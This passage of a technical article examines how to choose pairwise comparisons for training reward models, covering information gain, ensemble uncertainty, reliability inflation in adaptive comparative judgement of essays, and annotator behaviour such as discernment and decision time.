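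Suppose two weights each have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and annotators split five to five on ten comparisons with feature difference (2, −2). The variance for that pair falls from 8 to 0.38. The variance for a pair with feature difference (1, 1) stays at 2, because the ten answers gave no information about the sum of the weights. Both pairs have a predicted probability of one half, but by the formula, the next label on (2, −2) would provide 0.05 nats of information and a label on (1, 1) would provide 0.20.

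This method takes little computation, but it assumes that the features are right. If the network represents two very different responses by nearly the same numbers, x is small and so is v, however little the developer knows about what annotators would say. The calculation then classifies an unfamiliar pair as a known tie, and the developer may never ask annotators about it. An ensemble can make the same mistake if all its members miss the same difference between the responses.

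A confident prediction can also reflect ignorance. A model with thousands of weights can fit a few dozen labels almost perfectly and may then predict 95:5 for a pair on little evidence. If the difference d is estimated at 3 logits with a variance of 16, averaging over the plausible values of d gives a win probability of about 75% rather than 95%.

### Choosing the first comparisons

Before any annotator has answered, a developer with no reason to favour either response in any pair has to predict one half for every pair. Uncertainty sampling then can't rank the pairs, but expected information gain still can, because v depends on the features as well as the labels. If the weights have equal prior variances, it selects the pair with the largest feature difference.

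That first pair may be far from even. In the earlier pool of four pairs, the rule would start with the feature difference (3, 3), where annotators choose the first response 99.8% of the time. But the developer doesn't yet know which response they will choose, and a single answer shows that the sum of the two weights is probably positive. The expected gain is about 0.4 nats. Asking again after the first answer would bring much less.

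At this stage p(1 − p) is 1/4 for every pair, so rules that use only the features lose nothing by ignoring it. But they depend on the features being sensible. A search for the largest feature difference may find a broken or nonsensical response, and an untrained ensemble's disagreements reflect its random starting weights more than human taste.

For this reason, researchers often begin with some labels collected without active selection. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD occasionally did badly on its first few questions and recommended choosing those at random. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train an initial network on a small warm-up set before selection begins, although they report that their method also works without one. Choosing pairs at random also keeps the model's early mistakes from affecting which pairs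 are labeled.

### Does ensemble uncertainty find useful comparisons?

In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one by a selection rule and revealed its human label, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule was uncertainty sampling, and another picked the comparison on which an ensemble's predicted probabilities varied most. Neither rule produced a reward model that was significantly more accurate on new comparisons than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

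To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure each ensemble's errors and check whether its members disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. They suspected that the members were too similar because they had started from the same pretrained language model. If so, developers cannot fix the problem by adding more members of the same kind.

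Their models' predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a developer can tell known ties from unfamiliar pairs. A prediction of one half is correct for both groups if annotators choose the first response half the time in each.

The selection rule may also have mattered. The variance of the predicted probability is roughly [p(1 − p)]²v, whereas the expected information gain is roughly p(1 − p)v/2 when v is small. Selecting by variance therefore penalizes lopsided pairs more than selecting by information gain does. Zhou and Biyik compared expected information gain with ensemble-style disagreement and uncertainty sampling, using five methods of estimating uncertainty. These included an ensemble of five networks, a method that switches off random parts of one network, and their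 own method, which tracks uncertainty in a small set of directions in weight space. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

That result comes from an easier setting than language-model training. The main experiments trained small networks as reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes. Each task had 60 labels, which a program generated from the Bradley-Terry model. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowdworkers instead, no method predicted them well, which they attribute to differences in the workers' preferences. A single normal distribution for the scores cannot represent two groups of annotators who want opposite things.

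Melikidze and colleagues tested a related rule on language models. For each prompt, they took responses from 30 models and chose the pair whose win probability had the widest confidence interval. A large language model annotated the pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs improved by 0.297 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 0.278 for random pairs, a difference just below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful. The same pairs were worse than random ones for fine-tuning a language model directly. The model's average score on four other benchmarks rose by 0.016, against 0.046 with random pairs, a difference well above the researchers' threshold of 0.008.

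*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result for a selection rule it calls uncertainty-based, but the result has less bearing on expected information gain. The rule first picks prompts for which the language model's own responses are hard to predict, then picks pairs with a large predicted score difference. This doesn't measure v, because a prompt such as "write a poem" can produce very varied responses even if the developer knows exactly how annotators would score them.

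Work outside preference learning also gives mixed support. In one test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), models estimated people's ages from photographs. With an ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years when photographs were selected at random, 6.09 when they were selected for the highest estimated ignorance, and 6.77 when they were selected for the most label noise. In experiments on tabular data, however, *probly* (2026) found that most uncertainty methods did no better than random choice, and that total uncertainty, which includes noise, was a better guide than estimated ignorance alone. The paper suggests that noisy cases tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where labels help a classifier most. For reward models that score each step of a solution, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that an unpredictable answer and disagreement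 within an ensemble were complementary signals, which fits a formula that multiplies p(1 − p) by v.

A developer can check an ensemble before using it to decide how to spend a labelling budget. Gleave and Irving's test needs only an existing set of labels. The developer trains one model on all of them and the ensemble on a small part, then sees whether disagreement predicts error. Spending part of the budget on random pairs also helps, because they provide a fair comparison for the selection rule and can reveal errors on pairs where every member of the ensemble agrees.

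## What choosing close pairs does to the estimates

When software uses estimated scores to choose pairs, luck in the early answers affects which pairs it chooses later. Examiners encountered this problem before developers of reward models did. Since about 2008, researchers and exam boards have experimented with adaptive comparative judgement, in which judges compare pupils' essays two at a time and software pairs essays whose estimated scores are close. The method probably saves some comparisons, but it has produced reliability figures that are much too high.

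### Ranking essays without marks

Alastair Pollitt, formerly of the exam research group Cambridge Assessment, proposed comparison as an alternative to marking and later designed the adaptive version. Examiners differ in how severely they mark, and a complicated mark scheme gives them more room to disagree. Comparison cancels out their severity, as it did the generosity of Thurstone's judge. Pollitt justified adaptive pairing with the Fisher information argument that lopsided comparisons waste judgements.

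Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays. The software paired essays at random in the first round, then paired essays with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fourth round it estimated scores and paired essays whose estimates were close. The 23 judges made 3,519 comparisons, 2.2% of all possible pairs, and each essay appeared in about 12.5 of them on average.

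The study reported a reliability of 0.97. This figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), which researchers borrowed from Rasch analysis. If σ² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors,

SSR = (σ² − MSE) / σ² = 1 − MSE/σ².

Estimated scores vary partly because the essays differ and partly because of error. The SSR subtracts error's share of the variance from 1, which should leave the share that reflects real differences. In the geography study, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and a typical standard error of 0.81, so the SSR was 1 − 0.81²/4.96² = 0.97.

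The formula gives too high a reliability if something stretches the whole scale. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 logits and a standard error of 0.8, which gives an SSR of 0.84. If every estimate doubles and the standard errors stay the same, the SSR rises to 0.96, although the order of the essays hasn't changed. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) defines true reliability as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores, which stretching doesn't change. Only a simulation can measure it directly, because nobody knows the true scores of real essays.

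The geography scale looks stretched. The best essay scored 10.5 logits and the worst −12.7, so under the model the odds that a judge would prefer the best to the worst were about 12 billion to one. The estimated scores also correlated only 0.63 with examiners' marks, but this is weaker evidence, since markers of a similar question had agreed with each other at only 0.59.

### How early luck can stretch the scale

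Suppose, as an extreme example, that a large batch of essays are all equally good, so each judgement is effectively a coin toss. The software pairs the essays at random for three rounds. It then puts the essays with two or three wins in an upper half and the rest in a lower half, and afterwards pairs essays only within each half.

The winner of a comparison in the first three rounds reaches the upper half if it wins at least one of its other two rounds, which has a probability of 3/4. The loser reaches the upper half only if it wins both of its other rounds, which has a probability of 1/4. The winner therefore ends up in the upper half and the loser in the lower half with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the reverse happens with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. So among the comparisons that link the two halves, the essay from the upper half won nine times out of ten.

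All later comparisons are between essays in the same half, and they split evenly. The Bradley-Terry model predicts even splits between equal essays anywhere on the scale, so these results are consistent with any gap between the halves. As they accumulate, the estimated gap settles at log 9, or 2.2 logits, when the true gap is zero. Further judging lowers the standard errors but does not reduce the gap. After 20 more rounds the SSR would be about 0.87, even though the essays do not differ. With 20 rounds of random pairs instead, the estimated gap between the halves would shrink to about 0.25 logits.

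Real software is less rigid and real essays differ, so mistakes are easier to correct. A weak essay that wins its first few comparisons will soon meet strong essays and lose. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) notes that this correction can take several comparisons that add little information. The correction is weaker when the new opponents also owe their high estimates to luck, because the essay can then win half its comparisons and keep its inflated score. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer explain in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* that pairing essays on the basis of a few answers makes contradictory evidence less likely.

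The problem isn't visible in the likelihood. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* splits the probability of a complete record into two factors: the probability of the judges' answers given the pairs, which is the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the probability that the software chose those pairs given the earlier answers. Given those earlier answers, the second factor doesn't depend on the true scores, so it doesn't affect which scores fit best. The same record therefore gives the same estimates whether the software chose the pairs adaptively or at random. But adaptive pairing makes records with exaggerated differences more common, so the estimates are too far apart on average.

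A simpler experiment has the same property. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it first lands heads, and estimate the probability of heads as one divided by the number of tosses. This is the same maximum-likelihood estimate we would get from the same tosses if we had fixed their number in advance. But over many repetitions, it averages 0.69 instead of 0.5.

### Simulations and a trial with real essays

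Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate the SSR, giving values above 0.8 even from random data. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* reports that in Bramley's 2015 simulations, the SSR could be 0.95 when the true reliability was 0.70.

Pollitt replied that the simulations did not represent real assessments. His own simulations took a realistic spread of scores from earlier adaptive studies, but that spread was itself in dispute. Vitello and Bramley therefore tested the criticism in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017), using essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One panel of examiners compared 150 essays in pairs that the software chose adaptively,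 and a second panel compared the same essays in random pairs. Judges from the first panel also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, which was meant to pair each of the 20 with every other.

| Design | Essays | Judges | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of estimates (logits) | Reported SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97 |
| Random | the same 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |

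The all-play-all design had no adaptive pairing, so its scale could serve as a reference. The design was slightly incomplete because one judge dropped out and the researchers excluded another, who disagreed with the rest and took about a second per answer. When the researchers used the all-play-all scale to correct the spread of the adaptive estimates, their reliability fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The conference abstract gives 0.82 for this corrected figure and 0.70 for the random design, but the researchers later revised these to 0.84 and 0.72.

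The combined data from all three parts had a standard deviation of 1.52 logits, a third of the adaptive figure. An essay one standard deviation better than another would win 99% of comparisons on the adaptive scale and 82% on the combined one. The adaptive part alone also had a higher SSR than the combined data, even though the combined data contained more than twice as many comparisons.

Readers can roughly check the SSR that such studies report. A comparison carries at most 1/4 unit of information, so with n comparisons per essay the average squared standard error is at least about 4/n. The SSR therefore cannot exceed 1 − 4/(nσ²), where σ is the standard deviation. With 14.4 comparisons per essay and a standard deviation of 1.52, the limit is 0.88, however the software chooses the pairs. Reaching 0.97 would take at least 58 comparisons per essay.

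This is all consistent with the claim that close pairs carry more information. Even the corrected reliability of 0.84 is higher than the 0.72 from random pairs. The ratio of real variance to error variance, SSR/(1 − SSR), grows roughly in proportion to the information collected. It is 5.25 for the adaptive design and 2.57 for the random one. After allowing for the slightly different numbers of comparisons, each adaptive comparison seems to have given about as much information as 1.9 random ones.

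That estimate is probably too high. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.52, a random pair carries about 0.149 units of information on average, so perfectly even pairs would be only 1.7 times as informative. The two panels had different judges, and the correction may not have removed all the stretching. The scores from random pairs also correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the essay the judges compared and for another essay by the same pupil. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that adaptive pairing inflates the SSR than that it improves the ranking.

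### Correcting the estimates

Analysts often add a penalty to the likelihood to keep estimates finite and reduce bias. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* tests four:

- The epsilon adjustment, which the large platform No More Marking uses, moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons.
- The dummy-item penalty adds a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss against an imaginary average essay.
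- Firth's penalty adds half the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant to the log-likelihood.
- The alpha adjustment adds a tiny imaginary win and loss between every pair of essays.

In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, all four worked well when the pairs were random. With Swiss pairing, only the alpha adjustment came close to the true spread. The paper then applied all four to the GCSE essays and got the following standard deviations, in logits.

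| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | no finite value | 1.52 |
| Firth's penalty | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Epsilon adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Alpha adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Alpha adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The epsilon adjustment does little because it depends on each essay's share of wins, which adaptive pairing keeps near one half for good and bad essays alike. Firth's method removes the main part of the bias when the schedule doesn't depend on the answers, but here it does. The alpha adjustment does better because its imaginary results include the comparisons between distant essays that adaptive software avoids. In the coin-toss example, with 20 rounds after the split, an epsilon adjustment of 0.3 would reduce the false gap only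 from 2.20 to 2.09 logits, while an alpha adjustment of 0.3 would reduce it to 1.69.

No single penalty strength suits every study. A setting of 0.5 makes the adaptive estimates of the GCSE essays agree with the combined data but compresses the estimates from random pairs too much. The paper therefore recommends Firth's penalty for random pairs and a bootstrap correction for adaptive ones.

The bootstrap measures the bias by repeating the whole assessment on a computer. The analyst estimates the scores, then treats them as true. A program simulates new answers from those scores and reruns the pairing software, reusing only the first round of pairs from the original assessment. After many simulations, the analyst calculates how far the new estimates are, on average, above or below the scores that generated them, and subtracts that difference from the original estimates. If an essay's estimate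 is 2.0 logits and its simulated estimates average 2.6, the bias is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 1.4.

With 40 simulated assessments per correction, this reduced the bias almost to zero for both kinds of pairing, all three distributions of true scores and all four starting penalties. The simulations also give confidence intervals. But the analyst must know exactly how the software chose its pairs. The paper does not apply the bootstrap to the GCSE essays because that study's pairing algorithm was not available in enough detail. Anyone who collects labels adaptively needs to keep the selection code along with the answers to use this correction.

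### Changing how the software chooses pairs

Platforms responded to the criticism by making their software less adaptive. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Rangel-Smith and Lynch described changes at Digital Assess in 2018, including starting with pairs whose estimated scores were further apart. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* credits Bramley's critique with improving the product and says the results are now reliable, but RM Compare sells the software and has an interest in saying so.

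Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, changed the rule to allow for uncertainty. Their algorithm takes the essay with the largest standard error and draws its opponent at random, favouring essays with similar estimates less strongly when that standard error is large. An opponent 2 logits away is 61% as likely to be drawn as one with an equal estimate when the standard error is 2 logits, but only 0.03% as likely when it is 0.5 logits. The algorithm therefore starts with varied pairs and moves to close ones as evidence accumulates. However, it ignores the opponent's standard error, so it may still treat a score inflated by chance as established.

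*Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* proposes a rule that first pairs essays with similar wording, using information that doesn't depend on the judges, then gradually gives more weight to Fisher information. In simulations, the rule needed fewer judgements for accurate scores and reduced the inflation of the SSR. It should work best where similarly worded texts tend to be of similar quality.

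Verhavert and her colleagues' remedy is closer to adaptive testing, which avoids this bias because testers fix the difficulty of each question beforehand. Judges first compare a reference set of essays without adaptive pairing, and the analyst fixes the resulting scores. Judges then compare each new essay with a reference essay from the middle of the scale, and after that with reference essays whose scores are close to its current estimate. They never compare new essays with each other, so a score inflated by luck cannot inflate another. In a real assessment and a simulation, Verhavert and colleagues found that this method needed fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing without losing accuracy or increasing the spread. The reference set must be measured well, because an error in a reference essay's score affects every new essay compared with it.

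### Keeping some pairs random

An analyst can also reduce the bias by continuing to choose some pairs at random. In the coin-toss example, replacing 2 of the 20 later rounds with random pairs would cut the false gap from 2.20 to 1.16 logits. With scores as spread out as those of the GCSE essays, a random pair provides about 60% as much information as an even one, so making a tenth of the pairs random loses only about 4% of the total information. pairwiseLLM, a software package for pairwise comparison, similarly divides its comparisons among close pairs, broader links and coverage of the whole set.

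Inflation matters most when the SSR is used to decide when to stop, because a program that stops at 0.9 may do so long before the true reliability reaches that level. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 data sets from several disciplines and concluded that the SSR is a reasonable proxy for agreement between groups of judges if researchers require 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. The cases above, at 0.95 and 0.97, would still have passed. Kinnear and colleagues also found that ten comparisons per item were generally enough, whereas *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41, a figure that depends partly on the number of items and the spread of scores in its simulations.

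A more direct test is to have two separate panels judge the same items, with the software using only a panel's own answers to choose its pairs. If the two sets of scores agree, luck in the early rounds is unlikely to explain them, because each panel's luck was independent. If the judges tossed coins, the two sets would be uncorrelated even if each had a high SSR.

If the budget allows only one panel, the analyst can hold some random pairs out of the estimation. Suppose the model predicts that the higher-scored item will win 95% of the time in a group of these pairs, a difference of 3 logits, but it wins only 82% of the time, a difference of 1.5 logits. The estimated differences are then twice as large as they should be. With a spread like that of the GCSE essays, about 400 random pairs would measure this factor to within 10%. Dividing all the scores by it corrects the scale but not the order.

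Another reason a reward model's developer needs a random test set is that accuracy on selected close pairs can make a good model look little better than chance. Even a model with perfect scores predicts only 55% of answers correctly on pairs that annotators split 55:45. Accuracy on close pairs also gives little information about how often the model would prefer a seriously bad response.

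## How people answer close comparisons

The formula p(1 − p) for the information in one answer holds when annotators follow the logistic curve, and ranking pairs by the number of answers they need treats every answer as taking the same time. Real annotators differ in how well they can tell responses apart, sometimes lose concentration, and may think for longer when two responses are close. A 50:50 split can also come from two groups of annotators who firmly disagree, with nobody undecided.

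### Other response curves

Information is the squared slope of the response curve divided by the variance of the answer, so a different curve can change which pairs are most informative. Zhao and Jun list three standard curves: the logistic curve, Thurstone's normal curve and a straight line, p = (1 + d)/2, which only covers score differences between −1 and 1. A fourth assumption is that the annotator follows the logistic curve in 90% of comparisons and clicks at random in the rest. The table shows the information under each assumption as a percentage of that of an even pair. In the last column, p is the win probability before the random clicks.

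| Win probability p | Logistic | Normal | Straight line | Logistic with 10% random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 84% | 90% | 119% | 81% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 77% | 156% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 54% | 278% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 35% | 526% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 11% | 2,525% | 0.7% |

The normal curve also makes even pairs the most informative, but its information peak is flatter. Finding out which of the two curves annotators follow would take thousands of answers on pairs with known score differences, because once we rescale the normal curve to fit the logistic one, their win probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point.

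The straight line reverses the ranking, making even pairs the least informative. Its slope is constant, so the information falls as the variance of the answer rises, and that variance is highest for an even pair. With the curve p = (1 + sin d)/2, the squared slope falls in proportion to the variance, so every pair gives the same information. Even pairs are therefore the most informative only if the response curve flattens quickly enough as the gap grows. A straight line is implausible for large gaps, though, because it reaches certainty at d = 1 and then has to stop abruptly.

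Random clicks make the peak in information sharper, because the rare upsets carry most of the information on a lopsided pair, and random clicks produce upsets that look the same. If two responses are 6 logits apart, an attentive annotator picks the worse one about once in 400 comparisons, but one who clicks at random 10% of the time picks it about once in 20. An analyst who ignores random clicks will never estimate the gap between a heavily compared pair at much more than log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 logits, however large the true gap is.

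The best gap for measuring a feature's weight also depends on the curve. The better response should win 92% of the time with the logistic curve, 94% with the normal curve, and 88% when 10% of clicks are random.

Very lopsided pairs are still useful for detecting slips, since an attentive annotator almost always gets them right. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, removed 151 of 972 main judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Timing can also help detect slips. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), hired annotators took 150 seconds on average to rate responses. Large disagreements often came from annotators who gave several responses the same rating very quickly, or who took more than 1,000 seconds.

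### More and less discerning annotators

Attentive annotators can also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Suppose an annotator with discernment a answers as if every score difference were a times as large, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ad)).

Discernment works like the discrimination of a test question, so the information about d is a²p(1 − p). On an even pair, an annotator with half the usual discernment gives only a quarter of the usual information. On lopsided pairs the order can change:

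| Score difference d (logits) | Discernment 0.5 | Discernment 1 | Discernment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

At a gap of 4 logits, the most discerning of the three annotators almost never picks the worse response, so that annotator's answers give little information about the size of the gap. The least discerning one picks it 12% of the time. For a gap of d logits, the best discernment for measuring the gap is 2.40/d. The calculation is the same one that gave the best gap for measuring a weight.

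Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this result, that the most discerning annotator is not always the most informative. They conclude that developers should include people from other fields when they collect comparisons of, say, answers to legal questions. The theorem gives only limited support for that advice, because a developer who is free to choose the pairs can give a lawyer closer ones, where discernment always helps. But less discerning annotators can still be worth paying. For measuring a single weight, an annotator with half the discernment gives as much information on pairs twice as far apart, if such pairs exist.

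Their algorithm chooses the pair and the annotator together, by D-optimality. In a simulation with five unknown weights, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, choosing both at random left an average distance of 3.30 between the estimated and true weights. Choosing only the annotators by D-optimality reduced the distance to 2.16, choosing only the pairs reduced it to 1.48, and choosing both reduced it to 1.25.

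Liu and colleagues then tested the method on PRISM, a data set of human ratings of language-model responses that records which annotator gave each rating. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. Each trained reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each question. With labels collected in batches of 50, the chosen responses had an average human rating of 69.7 when the algorithm selected both pairs and annotators, 69.3 when it selected only annotators, 68.7 with random selection and 68.4 when it selected only pairs. Choosing annotators helped more than choosing pairs, the opposite of the simulation's result.

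These gains are small, and the method needs an estimate of each group's discernment on each topic before selection starts. A developer without earlier labels would have to pay for some. To make the estimates unique, Liu and colleagues also assume that all 14 groups are equally discerning on the first topic. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the data leave only one overall scale undetermined.

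### Consistency and decision time

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a small test of whether people are less consistent on close comparisons. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where they had first called one response "slightly better", so it was 74% (34 of 46) for the rest.

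The study therefore tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" response. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but the discarded answers may have been more useful for estimating scores. If a person's two answers to the same pair are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one answer is p(1 − p), or half the rate at which people change their answers. That gives 0.21 for the "slightly better" pairs and 0.13 for the others. The first figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 29 comparisons, and the calculation treats careless changes as if they were informative.

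Close choices should also take longer, according to the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches b, when they choose the first option, or −b, when they choose the second. The total drifts at an average rate u, which is positive if the first option is better. A more cautious person has a larger b. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two standard results about this process:

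p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bu))

average decision time = (b/u)(2p − 1).

The first is the Bradley-Terry model with d = 2bu, so one mechanism produces both the logistic curve and a prediction of decision time. For an exact tie, the average decision time is b².

We can also work out how much the time adds to the choice. The log-likelihood of a choice and its decision time t depends on u only through ±bu − u²t/2, with a plus sign if the person chose the first option. Its second derivative is −t, so the information about u is simply the average decision time. If we know the person's caution b, converting from u to d gives

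information from choice and time = (2p − 1)/(2d).

| Score difference d (logits) | Average decision time, compared with a tie | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time | Choice information per minute of deciding, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.197 | 0.231 | 85% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.190 | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.045 | 0.151 | 30% |
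| 4 | 48% | 0.018 | 0.121 | 15% |

If the developer records only choices, even pairs still give the most information per minute of deciding, because they add proportionally more information than time. If the developer also records decision times, every pair gives the same information per minute. Decision times add no information for an exact tie, but they more than triple it at a gap of 3 logits. Between 3 and 6 logits, the choice probabilities hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost half.

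Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their method estimates the score difference, up to a constant, by dividing the average choice (coded as 1 or −1) by the average decision time. Adding decision times improved the estimates mainly when preferences were strong, and did not worsen them when preferences were weak.

They then fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing data sets of choices and response times, and simulated a program that tries to find each person's favourite option within a time limit. The version that used response times made the fewest mistakes. Among the versions that used only choices, one that favoured close pairs did worse than one that treated all pairs alike. Favouring close pairs had done better in an earlier artificial test with moderately strong preferences, but in that test the program was given the true weights and every answer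 was treated as taking the same time. Both differences may have contributed. Based on the table, the extra time for close pairs seems too small on its own to reverse the ranking for a single pair, so errors in the estimated weights were probably important.

### The cost of a comparison

Annotators of language-model responses spend a lot of time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. If they spend most of that time reading, they need little more time for a close pair than for a lopsided one.

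An even pair gives less information per minute than a less even one only if it takes over 4% longer to answer than a 60:40 pair, 19% longer than a 70:30 pair or 56% longer than an 80:20 pair. These percentages match the extra questions that an easier test needs. If an 80:20 pair takes 7 minutes, the even pair has to take almost 11.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) measured reading times during preference judgments. Annotators spent 338 milliseconds per word when they disagreed with each other and 315 when they agreed, a difference of 7%. They read about the same proportion of the words in both cases. If even pairs took 7% longer to judge, 60:40 pairs would give more information per unit of time than even pairs, but 70:30 pairs would give less. The true difference in time between even and lopsided pairs could be larger, because disagreement is only a rough sign of a close pair. Two annotators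 answering independently would agree on a 70:30 pair only 58% of the time.

Shugan proposed another theory in 1980, in which close pairs take much more effort to judge. The effort is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in value, so the information per unit of effort is proportional to d²p(1 − p), which again peaks at 2.40 logits. Adding a fixed reading time moves the best pair closer to even. With 5 minutes of reading and 1/d² minutes of thinking, the best gap is about 0.9 logits, a 71:29 pair. But Shugan's formula gives an infinite effort for an exact tie, and real annotators would give up and guess. The drift-diffusion model seems more realistic for ties because it gives them a finite decision time.

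Response times are free to collect, but they are only useful if they mostly reflect the difficulty of the choice. If an annotator stops to answer the phone, the delay may make the pair look very close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a way of training reward models so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the estimated rewards. When the responses being compared are long, it is also hard to separate a few seconds of deciding from several minutes of reading.

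### The dispute over utility balance

Market researchers have faced the same question in conjoint analysis, where they ask customers to compare hypothetical products and use the answers to estimate how much customers value each feature. They use the term "utility balance" for matching products of nearly equal value.

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued for making the products in each question more evenly matched. Researchers had usually designed their questions as if every feature were worth nothing to customers. Huber and Zwerina instead used reasonable guesses about the values to balance the products. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong. Huber and Zwerina did not aim for perfect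 balance, because they also wanted the features to vary independently and to differ between the products in a question.

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, criticize utility balance, but for questions that ask for ratings rather than choices. They studied Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a popular program that asks customers to rate how much they prefer one product to another, and chooses pairs that seem nearly equal in value to that customer. In the usual model of ratings, the noise is the same whatever the gap in value, so p(1 − p) drops out of the information matrix and balance has no benefit. Balance also has a drawback, because the overall scale of the weights can't be estimated from exactly balanced pairs. In a simulation, the program's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set in which the features varied independently.

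Hauser and Toubia also found a bias in which the pair that looks most balanced is often one whose gap the program has underestimated, just as an auction bidder may win by overestimating the value of the prize. In their simulation, this made a feature worth 10 appear to be worth 11.8, and one worth 100 appear to be worth 111.6.

Averages over many customers could be wrong in the opposite direction. If a program asks each customer to rate whichever of two features they seem to value less, the ratings of each feature will come mostly from the people who care least about it. In a simulation with varied customers, the average values were 41% too low. A developer who adapts the pairs to each annotator and then pools the answers could have a similar problem.

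Hauser and Toubia agree with Huber and Zwerina that balance can help in choice questions. When Hauser and Toubia tested an adaptive method for these questions, they found no significant bias of this kind, and efficiency was 3% higher than for fixed questions. They also prove that the best choice questions become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate. This is consistent with the logit scale, which measures differences relative to noise. If the best gap is 2.40 logits and the noise halves, the best gap in dollars also halves.

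Liu et al. (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, responded that an analyst who relies only on the likelihood can ignore how the program chose its questions. The same is true of adaptive comparative judgement, but the estimates there were still too far apart on average.

The two sides also disagreed about whether balanced questions make people answer more carefully. Hauser and Toubia cite a suggestion by Haaijer and colleagues that people take longer over balanced choices and therefore make fewer errors. But in Hauser and Toubia's own data on laptop bags, the response error was 16% larger for the balanced rating questions than for the fixed ones. If balance also raised the standard deviation of the noise by 16% in choices between language-model responses, an even pair would lose about 26% of its information, making it no more informative than a 75:25 pair without the extra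 noise. However, the evidence for this increase comes from ratings of a single product.

### Indifference and disagreement

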